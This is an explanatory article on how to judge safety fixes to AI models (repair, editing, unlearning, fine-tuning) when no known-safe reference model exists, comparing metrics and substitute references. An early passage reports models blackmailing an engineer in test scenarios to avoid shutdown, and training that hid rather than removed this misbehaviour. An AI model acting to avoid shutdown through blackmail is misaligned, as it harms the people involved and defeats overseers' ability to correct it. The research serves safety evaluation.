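# How to judge a safety fix when no known-safe reference model exists

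## What a safety fix is and what a safe reference model would settle

A safety fix is a change to an already trained AI model meant to remove a known fault, such as an unsafe output, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, or knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. Usually the developer alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The evaluator then has to check whether the fault is gone and whether the fix also removed useful behaviour. This would be easy if there were a correct version of the same model to compare against, but developers almost never have one.

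In 2025 Anthropic reported that language models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Its researchers then generated tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure and trained models to behave well in them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that went through this training, almost never resorted to blackmail on the test. But it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from the training scenarios. In experiments, this kind of training also failed to improve results on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

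The audits showed that the fix was not the success that the blackmail score alone suggested. But an audit for misbehaviour does not measure whether the model has become worse at tasks such as writing code.

### Four kinds of fix

Most work on network repair comes from software engineering and formal methods. The repairer starts with a trained network, a set of inputs it gets wrong, and the right output for each, and produces a new network that should handle those inputs correctly. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) use an image classifier that performs well on a standard dataset but labels a photograph of a fox squirrel "sea lion" with 99% confidence. In *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, You, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort the methods by how much of the network they touch: some train the whole model further on new or reselected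 data, others adjust particular layers, and others target the neurons that seem responsible. A repairer can also leave the old network in place and attach extra units that correct its output, which *PRUNE* (2025) classes separately as patching. The set of faulty inputs can be infinite. For a network that steers an aircraft away from collisions, Sotoudeh and Thakur consider the rule that it must never turn towards an attacking aircraft that is within a certain distance, which covers infinitely many situations.

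Knowledge editing changes a single piece of knowledge in a language model, such as an outdated answer to the question of who holds an office. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) writes θ for the original model, θ′ for the edited one and k for the knowledge to change, and sets two conditions: θ′(k) ≠ θ(k), and θ′(k′) = θ(k′) for every other piece of knowledge k′. An edit may insert a new fact, modify an old one or erase it. Some methods rewrite the weights where the fact seems to be stored, while others leave the weights unchanged and keep the correction in an external memory. Taken literally, the first condition requires only a different answer, so whoever writes the edit has to supply the correct one.

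Unlearning aims to remove the influence of some of the training data from a model. Privacy law first motivated the field, because people may ask a company to delete their data and a trained model can still carry traces of it. Developers can also use unlearning against harmful or poisoned data. Write A for the training procedure, D for the full training data and U for the part to forget. The unlearning procedure takes in U and the trained model A(D). *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) says the result should be indistinguishable from the retrained model, i.e. a model trained from the start on D without U. Exact methods speed up the retraining, whereas approximate methods skip it and alter the weights directly. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) distinguishes unlearning, which erases knowledge for the sake of privacy, from knowledge editing, which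 deals with conflicts between pieces of knowledge, but acknowledges that the techniques overlap.

Safety fine-tuning continues a language model's training on examples of how it should respond to dangerous and ordinary requests. In the simplest version, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes, the developer mixes ordinary prompts and good answers with toxic prompts and safe refusals, then adjusts the weights to make each target reply more probable, word by word. *RISA* (2026) notes that developers can also train on people's preferences between pairs of replies, or on a written set of principles. The resulting model should decline harmful requests and still answer the rest. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open Nvidia model, describes training for both aims with preference pairs in which a safe reply is preferred to an unsafe one when the prompt is harmful,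 and a helpful reply is preferred to a needless refusal when the prompt is harmless.

### Three questions about every fix

All four kinds of fix raise the same questions. Is the fault gone on the cases the developer used to make the fix? Is it gone on similar cases? What else changed?

Two requests from *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) illustrate the differences between efficacy, generalisation and collateral damage. If a chatbot gives practical instructions when asked "How do I shoot someone?", its developer might fine-tune it to refuse. Efficacy is how far the fix removes the fault on the cases it was given, so the tester asks that question again. Generalisation is how far the fix also removes the fault on similar cases it was not given, such as the same request in other words or another language, or a question about stabbing. Collateral damage is the loss of behaviour that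 was acceptable before the fix and that the fix was not meant to change. Examples include the chatbot now refusing "Where can I shoot a good photo?" or getting worse at arithmetic, which nobody would think to test from the wording of the original fault.

A fix can do well on one question and badly on another. The blackmail training had high efficacy but poor generalisation. A chatbot that refuses every request has perfect efficacy and generalisation, but it is useless. Leaving a chatbot unchanged causes no collateral damage, but it does not fix the problem.

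Sotoudeh and Thakur ask for efficacy and generalisation too, and they add locality, the requirement that the repaired network behave as the original did on inputs unlike the faulty ones. Locality is close to the absence of collateral damage, but the two can differ. If the chatbot used to recommend a hilltop for photographs and now recommends an equally good riverbank, the change violates locality but nothing is lost. If it gave bad tax advice before the fix and gives the same bad advice afterwards, locality is perfect. Testing for locality requires only the model as it was just before the fix, while testing for collateral damage also requires knowing which of that model's answers were acceptable.

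You et al. express this dependence in a formula. They measure what they call backward compatibility as P(M′(x) ≠ y | M(x) = y), the probability that the fixed model M′ gets an input wrong given that the unrepaired model M got it right. Here y is the correct answer, which somebody has to supply.

### What a known-safe model would settle

A reference model is a model whose behaviour counts as correct, against which the evaluator compares the fixed one. If it were known to be safe and correct on everything, it would supply y for every input. Consider a question with a single right answer. The evaluator could place each input in one of five rows:

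| Unrepaired model | Fixed model | What happened | What the two models show without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | behaviour kept | no change |
| wrong | wrong, same answer | fault remains | no change |
| wrong | right | fault removed | change |
| right | wrong | collateral damage | change |
| wrong | wrong, new answer | one fault replaced another | change |

Without the reference model, an evaluator can sort the five outcomes into only two groups, unchanged answers and changed ones. An unchanged answer may be a good one that the fix preserved or a fault that it missed. A changed answer may be a repair, damage to a good answer, or a new mistake in place of an old one. The evaluator therefore cannot use the number of changes to determine whether the fix did more good than harm.

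Even with a perfect reference model, an evaluator would still need to use judgment on open-ended text. The reference model would give one acceptable reply to a prompt that might have many, so when the fixed model replied differently, the evaluator would have to decide whether its reply was worse.

The simplest reason there is no known-safe reference model is that a developer who had one would deploy it and discard the faulty model. Retraining with better data might produce one, but Sotoudeh and Thakur put the training time at days or weeks even for the squirrel classifier, which is tiny by present standards. They add that the original data may be private medical information, sensitive intellectual property, or lost. *PRUNE* also mentions the case of a user who obtained the network from a third party and never had its training data.

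Even with enough money and data, retraining does not yield the old model minus its fault. Sotoudeh and Thakur warn that it can change the network's behaviour in arbitrary ways and introduce new bugs, and *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) reports that it does not always correct the defect that prompted it. *RepTran* (2026) accordingly treats retraining and repair as complementary, since retraining is meant to improve overall performance and repair to make a controlled change. In unlearning, the retrained model defines success, but it guarantees only that certain data played no part in training, and it can still have other faults.

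### The test oracle problem

The remaining reason is that nobody knows enough to write down the right output for many of the things people ask of a language model. Software testers have faced this difficulty since the 1970s. They call it the test oracle problem, where a test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour in the system under test. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a ground truth oracle as one that always gives the right answer, and adds that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. A known-safe reference model would be a ground truth oracle in the form of a model.

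Some conventional programs lack an oracle because of their purpose. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", which nobody would need if the answer were already available. Learned systems lack an oracle for a further reason. A programmer can check a payroll system against its specification, but a trained model's behaviour comes from data. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) observes that testers therefore have no defined expected values to compare with the actual ones. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) counts the oracle problem among the field's key problems.

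How severe the problem is depends on the behaviour. Anyone can label a photograph of a squirrel, and the aircraft rule is a complete oracle for the one property it describes. In the blackmail scenario, the model clearly should not blackmail the engineer, but it is much harder to specify what it should do instead, given its goal and the information it has. Anthropic's researchers ran into this difficulty when they tried to select good training examples with an automated scorer. The approach did poorly, and Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the scorer was a bad judge of appropriate behaviour in that setting.

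Testers who lack a full oracle use partial ones, which work for only some inputs or properties. Much of the work of evaluating a safety fix is choosing these substitutes, and the oldest kind is the previous version of the system.

### Regression testing, and where the comparison with software fails

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to gain confidence that the change has not broken what already worked. The simplest form is to rerun every existing test, which Yoo and Harman (2010) call retest-all in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*. Barr and colleagues point out that regression testing assumes the previous version can serve as an oracle for existing functionality. This assumption is reasonable for a corrective change, because the program's intended behaviour stays the same and only the faulty code changes.

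A repaired image classifier fits that description, but unlearning often does not. A model that used to answer a question about dangerous pathogens accurately was doing what its developer wanted at the time, and after the fix the developer wants no answer. Barr and colleagues would class this as a change in requirements, where the old oracle no longer holds for the affected inputs and the tester needs a new one. The tester must then decide which inputs are affected and which are ordinary biology.

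Testing a trained network also differs in practice from testing conventional software, where every test can pass before a change, so any failure afterwards stands out. A trained network never reaches that state, as *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair* notes, and some failures after a fix were there before it. Language models can also give different replies to the same prompt on different runs. *You've Changed* (2025) warns that testers must therefore prepare for large samples, which they can analyze with statistical tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen set of high-value test cases after every change of model or prompt. It looks for broken constraints, such as new factual errors, weakened refusals or leaks of sensitive information, and doesn't require identical text, because a change of wording doesn't matter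 by itself.

These differences make regression testing more laborious but don't undermine it. The structure of a neural network creates a more serious problem. In ordinary software, a tester can often identify the tests that run only unchanged code. Yoo and Harman report that these are called reusable tests, and that the standard advice is that testers don't need to run them on the new version. The unchanged code also gives some assurance about inputs that no test covers. In a typical neural network, every input passes through the same weights, so separating changed parts from unchanged ones helps the tester very little.

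Sotoudeh and Thakur show the effect in a network small enough to follow by hand. It has one input x, one output and three hidden units, each of which passes on a signal only when the sum reaching it is positive. The third unit switches on when x exceeds 1. Doubling the weight from the input to that unit changes the output where the unit was already active, so that it rises with x instead of staying flat. The unit also now switches on at 0.5, which changes the output for inputs between 0.5 and 1, where the unit previously had no influence. Inputs below 0.5 are unaffected in this small network, but Sotoudeh and Thakur note that in deeper networks, changing any one weight can change the output function in every region. A large language model has billions of weights, and a fine-tuning run may adjust all of them.

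Some fixes restore a partial boundary between the inputs they affect and those they don't. Zhang and colleagues describe an editing method, SERAC, that leaves the original model unchanged and uses a classifier to send some questions to a separate model holding the corrected facts. The other questions still get the original model's answer, so the risk of collateral damage comes from the classifier's mistakes. A fix that changes shared weights has no such boundary, so an old test that still passes is evidence only about its own input and perhaps similar inputs.

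## What can stand in for the missing safe model

Without a known-safe model, an evaluator has to compare the fixed model with something that is reliable about only part of its behaviour. There are seven main substitutes:

| Substitute | What the evaluator needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | The original data and nearly the full cost of training | How the model would behave if certain data had played no part |
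| Retrain at smaller scale, or of the last stage only | A fraction of that cost | The same, but for a smaller model or for data from that stage |
| Checkpoint from before the fault entered | A saved copy, and knowledge of when the fault entered | How the model behaved without the fault |
| Model trained on filtered data | A full training run and a filter | How a model behaves if it never learned a topic |
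| Unrepaired model | Nothing extra | Which answers the fix changed |
| Written specification | Agreement on what the model should do | Whether the model breaks a stated rule |
| Test without a second model | Usually some data known to be in or out of the training set | Whether traces of particular data remain |

### The retrained model

The retrained model is the usual ideal in unlearning, but it takes a long time to produce. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) removed 100 of the 1,000 classes from an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs. Retraining took 4,667 minutes (more than three days), while the unlearning methods that used only the forget set took 25 to 34 minutes.

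A model retrained without the removed data can show whether that data did any harm. In *Not Every Subject Should Stay*, Vedernikov (2026) studied a model that judges from video how engaged a person is, and removed from the training data the three people whose clips the model had fitted worst. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 68.91% to 70.49% after unlearning and to 70.68% after retraining without them. Removing them seems to have helped, and unlearning achieved 89% of the gain from retraining. Unlearning took 22% as much computing as the original training run, while retraining took 98%. However, the validation set had only 1,071 clips, so the gain from retraining was only 19 more clips judged correctly, and another random seed might have changed it.

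The choice of reference also affects how large the collateral damage appears. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the original classifier scored 76.5% on test images from the 900 classes it was meant to keep, and the retrained one scored 75.6%. A classifier treated with an unlearning method called DUCK scored 74.5%, which is 2.0 points below the original but only 1.1 points below the retrained one.

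Retraining doesn't produce one definite model either, because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Each run is a draw from a distribution of possible models. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) therefore defines unlearning by comparing distributions. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model Θ′ and the retrained model Θ_R to come from the same distribution, written L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R). Approximate unlearning requires the distance between the two distributions to be at most some tolerance τ.

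Retrained reference models can differ widely from one another. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports that rebuilding the retrained reference from independent draws shifted the results for individual facts by 0.93 nats of log-probability at the 90th percentile, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. If an unlearned model differs from a single retrained model by less than this, it may be no further from that model than a second retrained model would be. An evaluator with enough compute should therefore train several.

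Li and colleagues list ways to compare models by the distance between their activations (the signals inside the network), weights or distributions, and consider distance between distributions the strongest guarantee. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, warn that differences between weights are sensitive to training randomness. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, generated samples and compared the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models assigned to them. Methods with nearly perfect scores on the usual measures failed to match the retrained model, and many produced a model further from it than the original was before unlearning.

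Language models are usually trained in several stages, and the order of the stages matters too. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same four datasets in different orders, then used the same method to make each copy unlearn the safety dataset, which had taught it to refuse. One method they tested, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the data to be unlearned. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when the safety dataset had come first and by 2.9 when that dataset had come last. Across the models and methods they tested, the loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, varied by more than 20% depending on the order.

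Yu and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that gradient ascent drives two such copies apart exponentially, so they can't both stay close to the same retrained model. The proof and experiments cover only methods that use only the forget set. For such a method, a good match with a retrained model is weak evidence that it would work on a model with a different training history.

Even a perfect match with the retrained model wouldn't show that the fixed model is safe. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still answer a "forgotten" question because the same information appears elsewhere in its data. It may also invent a plausible wrong answer because it lacks the evidence, and it may lack useful abilities. Suppose a developer has to remove worked mathematical solutions it trained a model on without permission. The retrained model may be worse at mathematics,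 and if so, successful unlearning should make the fixed model worse too. An evaluator who used the original model as the reference would count that loss as collateral damage.

### Cheaper retraining and earlier checkpoints

If the fault came from fine-tuning data, the developer can return to the model as it was before fine-tuning and repeat only that stage without the bad examples. This takes much less compute than full retraining, but it removes only what the model learned during fine-tuning. If the model also picked up the same knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage on general text, the new reference model will still have it.

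A developer can also run the whole experiment on a smaller model. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* uses small and mid-sized models because it needed retrained references for 45 combinations of model and random seed. But a fix that works at small scale may fail at a larger one. Kim and colleagues found that two methods, random labelling and SalUn, did well on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small images. On the much larger ImageNet, the same methods reduced test accuracy on the kept classes to 13% and 19%, compared with 76% for the retrained model.

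A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. If the developer kept one from before training introduced the fault, using it as a reference takes almost no work, but it lacks everything the model learned afterwards. If the bad data made up the last of four fine-tuning stages, the checkpoint from just before that stage is an excellent reference, because retraining without the stage would produce the same model, apart from randomness. If the bad data made up the first stage, the checkpoint lacks the three later stages, so the evaluator can't use it to check whether the fix damaged what the model learned in them. If the bad data was scattered throughout pretraining, no useful checkpoint exists.

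Yoon and colleagues accept all these proxies when full retraining is infeasible, provided the developer states what the proxy does and does not approximate.

### Models trained on filtered data

Another option is to filter a whole topic out of the training data and train a model from scratch on what remains. This resembles the retrained model, except that the forget set is whatever the filter catches rather than an exact list of documents.

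O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) each. One model used unfiltered data, and the others used data without text related to biological threats. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. In the full version, a small classifier then selected which flagged documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, so almost all the computation needed to build such a reference model goes into training.

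The filtered models had much less knowledge of the removed topic, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss on tests of unrelated abilities. They also compared these models with circuit breaking, a fix that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. The two approaches performed similarly on direct questions. But after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat text itself. Direct questions alone would not have shown whether a model lacked the knowledge or merely did not express it.

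O'Brien and colleagues suggest using their models to test unlearning, but a filtered model can mislead as a reference. Their stricter filter used the blocklist alone and removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, because they preferred removing too much to missing something. If an unlearned model kept more harmless biology knowledge than the filtered one, it would look less successful even though it was more useful. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that removing so much text may change behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks don't cover.

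A filtered model isn't necessarily safe, either. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, because other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. Filtering would probably be a poor way to get a reference model for a fault like blackmail.

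### The unrepaired model

The unrepaired model is always available, but it shows only which answers changed, not whether they improved. Suppose an evaluator runs both models on 1,000 inputs, of which the unrepaired model got 60 wrong, and the two models agree on 93%. The fix has changed 70 answers, and each of these outcomes is possible:

| Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken | Wrong answers replaced by other wrong ones | Accuracy of the fixed model |
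|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| 0 | 10 | 60 | 93% |
| 0 | 70 | 0 | 87% |

Only 60 answers were originally wrong, so at least 10 of the 70 changes must have broken a right answer. From the agreement figure, the evaluator can tell only that the fix broke between 10 and 70 right answers. Higher agreement isn't always better, since a perfect fix would score 94% and a fix that did nothing would score 100%. Fidelity drawdown, which is used in network repair to measure lost agreement with the faulty network, has the same ambiguity. The evaluator can resolve it by checking the 70 changed answers, which is much less work than checking all 1,000 but still requires somebody who knows the right answers.

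The unrepaired model can also help estimate how a retrained model would behave. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes that a model should respond to forgotten examples as it does to examples outside its training data. The method runs the unrepaired model on these held-out examples and uses its predictions as the target for the forget set. This avoids retraining, but the target is only approximate because the unrepaired model's weights still reflect the data to be forgotten.

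### A written specification

A specification can settle whether a model breaks a particular rule, as it does for the aircraft that must never turn towards an attacker. For language models, the specification is hard to write. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a rule against helping to make bombs should cover only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. They also ask whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Two developers could answer these questions differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

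Turning the specification into a test can introduce further errors. WMDP-Bio tests weapons-related biology knowledge using multiple-choice questions with four options each. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model could therefore appear to have dangerous knowledge that it lacks. They dropped every question that three other language models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

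### Does unlearning need a reference model?

Researchers disagree about what an unlearning claim should rest on. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, and to tie every such claim to a stated reference model. They object that many papers report success once the model stops answering questions about the forget set correctly. A model that refuses to answer passes such a test, whereas a retrained model might still give partly correct answers. Some researchers use TOFU, an unlearning benchmark that comes with a retrained reference model, without comparing their models to it.

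One objection is that developers often need only to prevent disclosure. This is persuasive for many safety fixes, because a developer who wants a model to stop helping with biological weapons has no particular reason to make it resemble a model trained without certain virology papers. Yoon and colleagues agree that the goal is legitimate, but they would call it suppression and judge it as suppression. The distinction matters in practice when others can modify the model, as the Wikipedia fine-tuning shows. Another objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model for every deletion request. Yoon and colleagues reply that even if a claim is hard to test, that doesn't justify replacing it with an easier one under the same name.

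If no retrained model is available, Kim and colleagues propose comparing the unlearned model's internal representations with those of the original. They use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Lower similarity would suggest more thorough unlearning.

Similarity to the original model is hard to interpret, as Kim and colleagues' results show. When they removed 100 random classes, the original and retrained models were 88% similar, so a high score can be correct. Gradient ascent, random labelling and SalUn produced models with very low similarity to the original, but these models had collapsed and were just as unlike the retrained one. The right score lies somewhere between very low and very high, and finding it requires the retrained model that the proxy was supposed to replace. Kim and colleagues call reliable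 evaluation without such a model a significant open challenge.

Other tests look for traces of the forgotten data in the unlearned model alone. A membership inference attack tries to guess whether an example was in the training data, often from how confident the model is about it. Tu and colleagues note that these attacks make mistakes, so even a model retrained without the forgotten data won't necessarily get the best score. They propose a corrected measure that averages over many ways of dividing the data, so that each example is equally likely to be in the forget set or in a test set the model never used. Under this measure, a retrained model gives the attacker an advantage of exactly zero. However, to calculate the measure, the evaluator has to train and unlearn models on several divisions of the data.

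Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, avoid additional training altogether. Their idea is that examples a model trained on leave a shared influence on its weights, which makes its internal responses to them statistically dependent. The test has four steps:

1. Take a group of examples from the forget set, split it randomly into two halves and record the model's activations for each.
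2. Measure the dependence between the halves with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC = Tr(KHLH)/(n−1)². Here n is the number of examples in each half, K and L hold the pairwise similarities within each half, and H centres them. Values near zero indicate independence.
3. Shuffle one half 200 times to get a distribution of values, and do the same for a group known to be in the training data and a group known to be outside it.
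4. Count the forget-set group as forgotten if its distribution is closer to that of the outside group.

Zhang and colleagues first tried this on retrained image classifiers, where they knew which examples had been in training. They measured classification accuracy with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without 5% of the data, the score was 0.87 with groups of 400 images and 0.99 with groups of 2,000. For a smaller network trained on photographs of house numbers without 10% of the data, it was only 0.50 with groups of 400 and 0.73 with groups of 2,000.

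They then removed 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data with several unlearning methods and tested groups of 1,000 forgotten images:

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten images | Success rate of a membership attack | Groups classed as outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.3% | 0.30 | 87% |
| Random-label | 98.6% | 0.29 | 84% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 3% |

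The membership attack did not distinguish these four models, while the independence test showed a large difference between Random-label and Unroll. But Random-label classified the images it was meant to forget much more accurately than the retrained model did, so its high score on the independence test doesn't prove that it had forgotten them.

The theory behind the test is also weaker than the experiments. Zhang and colleagues' derivation cancels most of the terms by treating the two halves as independent, but the same step would also cancel the term that is supposed to remain. The experiments used image models, mostly small classifiers, so they provide little evidence about large language models.

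The test also needs suitable comparison groups. In one setting, randomly chosen groups did not show the expected difference between training and outside data, so the test could not be used. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test may also misclassify general forgetting as unlearning, so a fix that badly damaged the model's representations might pass.

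## Network repair: specifications, accuracy loss and agreement with the faulty network

Network repair usually relies on a formal specification instead of a safe model. The specification is a rule precise enough for a computer to check, and it consists of a region of inputs, Φ_in, and a set of permitted outputs, Φ_out. A network N satisfies the rule if N(x) lies in Φ_out for every x in Φ_in. Provable repair methods change a faulty network until a computer can prove that the rule holds throughout the region, which usually contains infinitely many inputs.

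The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft that use small neural networks in place of large tables of advice. A network receives a few numbers describing an encounter, such as the position and flight direction of the other aircraft (the intruder). It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) uses the safety property that the network must advise "strong right" whenever a nearby intruder is coming from the left. Here Φ_in is a box of nearby positions and approaches from the left, and Φ_out contains every output in which "strong right" scores at least as high as each of the other four advisories.

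### How a repair reaches a proof

The units in these networks pass on a signal only when it is positive. This divides the inputs into regions within which the output is a linear function of the input. If the permitted outputs form a convex shape with flat sides, every input in a region gives a permitted output whenever the region's corners do. Sotoudeh and Thakur use this fact to replace requirements on infinitely many inputs with requirements on a finite list of corners.

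The Provable Repair method makes two copies of the network. The first copy determines which units are on for a given input, and the second computes the output using that pattern. The method changes only one layer of the second copy, so the pattern stays fixed and the output changes in proportion to the change in the weights. Finding the smallest sufficient change is therefore a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

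The three-unit network described earlier shows how this works. It outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Suppose the specification demands an output between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Write Δ₂ and Δ₃ for the changes to the weights into the second and third units, and Δ₄ for the change to the third unit's constant term. Then:

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

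The solution with the smallest total change is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. But even a minimal change to the weights can greatly change the network's behaviour. This repair also changes the output at every other positive input. At x = 0.9, which the specification doesn't mention, the output falls from −0.9 to −1.44. At x = 1 the output now jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47, although the original network had no jumps.

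A repairer can also use ordinary training, but this requires a correct output for each faulty input. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, note that finding these outputs "normally requires a safe model as a reference", which is usually unavailable. Their method computes every output the network can produce from the specified input region. It traces the unsafe outputs back to the inputs that cause them, adds the corners of those unsafe input regions to the training data, and trains the network further. It repeats these steps until no unsafe inputs remain and performance is above a threshold.

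Yang and colleagues train the network toward the nearest permitted output instead of the safe model's answer. If y is the unsafe output and Δy is the shortest step to the edge of the unsafe set, the training target is ŷ = y + (1 + α)Δy, where α is a tiny positive number that moves the target just past the edge. This keeps the correction small, but the nearest permitted output isn't necessarily the best one.

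### The measures and the tests they came from

N is the unrepaired network, N′ is the repaired one, and acc_S is accuracy on a set of inputs S. The repair set R contains the cases used to make the repair, the generalisation set G contains similar cases, and the drawdown set D contains unrelated ones.

| Measure | Formula | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | acc_R(N′) | Right answers for the repaired cases |
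| Generalisation | acc_G(N′) − acc_G(N) | Right answers for similar cases |
| Drawdown | acc_D(N) − acc_D(N′) | Right answers for unrelated cases |
| Function change | Average of ‖N′(x) − N(x)‖ over a set of inputs | Only the two networks |
| Negative side effect | Correct regions outside the patch that become incorrect ÷ all correct regions outside the patch | A specification for those regions |
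| Fidelity drawdown | Share of D on which N and N′ choose different answers | Only the two networks |

Sotoudeh and Thakur used the first three measures to test Provable Repair. Repair papers such as *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) and *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) still cite this method. In one test, they repaired an image classifier on 752 photographs of a kind that these networks often misclassify, and measured drawdown on about 500 ordinary photographs. Provable Repair corrected all 752 with a drawdown of 5.3 points. Fine-tuning on the same photographs also corrected them all, but drawdown was 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings. A more cautious version of fine-tuning caused no drawdown but left more than 80% of the photographs misclassified. The 5.3-point figure is somewhat optimistic, because Sotoudeh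 and Thakur tried the repair on each of ten layers and reported the one with the lowest drawdown on those same 500 photographs.

The results on handwritten digits were less one-sided. The faulty network classified only 19.5% of foggy digits correctly. Provable Repair on the last layer raised this by 46.0 points, with a drawdown of 5.9 on clear digits. Fine-tuning did better on both measures with one learning rate (a gain of 60.0 and a drawdown of 3.2) and worse on both with another (37.7 and 31.4). Fine-tuning could match or beat the provable method on sampled images, but only with the right settings and without a guarantee for the images between the samples.

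For ACAS Xu, Sotoudeh and Thakur chose a network that violates a property permitting two of the five advisories. The property covers a five-dimensional region, but their method could handle only two dimensions in a network of this size, so they repaired ten randomly chosen flat slices of the region. They then tested 5,466 other violations, along with 5,466 points that the faulty network had handled correctly:

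| Method | Violations still present | Correct points broken |
|---|---|---|
| Provable Repair | 290 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 216 | 650 |

Fine-tuning removed slightly more of the violations, but it also made 12% of the previously correct points incorrect. It would have scored better in an evaluation that measured only generalisation.

The faulty network also helped define the right answers in this test. The linear program can't handle a choice between two advisories, so Sotoudeh and Thakur required whichever one the faulty network already scored higher. This is a sensible way to limit change, but it isn't evidence that the chosen advisory is the better one.

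Fu and Li object that limiting how much the weights change doesn't limit how much the function changes. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the original network f in place and adds a patch network h, so that the repaired output is f(x) + h(x). One part of the patch calculates the correction, and another part, which equals 1 inside the faulty region and drops quickly to 0 outside it, switches the correction off outside that region.

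They compared the two methods on a simplified ACAS Xu network with 87 faulty linear regions. To measure negative side effects, they used the mirror image of the property they were repairing, which requires the network to advise "strong left" if the intruder is near and approaching from the right. The original network satisfied this mirror property in 79 regions, and they counted how many of those each repair broke. There was no test data, so they also measured accuracy on the training data, where the original network scored 97.9%.

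| Faulty regions repaired | REASSURE: side effect | REASSURE: accuracy | Provable Repair: side effect | Provable Repair: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 98.1% | 4% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 0% | 98.1% | 8% | 83.1% |
| 50 | 0% | 98.1% | 8% | 83.8% |
| 87 | 0% | 97.8% | 0% | 85.6% |

The last row shows the risk of relying on one measure. After Provable Repair corrected all 87 regions, the negative side effect was zero, but accuracy had fallen by 12.3 points. The side-effect test covered only 79 regions, and the damage was outside them. The average function change was also only 0.0014 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but a small change in scores can alter the advice if the top two advisories have nearly equal scores.

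The comparison may understate how well Provable Repair performs, since Fu and Li had to add an outside tool to apply it to three-dimensional inputs. But the measures disagree regardless of which method is better.

### Inputs without labels

Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, had no labelled answers for their ACAS Xu inputs and so couldn't calculate drawdown. They used fidelity drawdown instead. They tested their own method, PatchPro, and four others on 35 networks that all violated the same property. The table gives averages over the 35 networks, with fidelity drawdown measured on 5,000 test inputs:

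| Method | Known violations repaired | Fidelity drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| PatchPro | 100% | 0% |
| ART | 100% | 5.2% |
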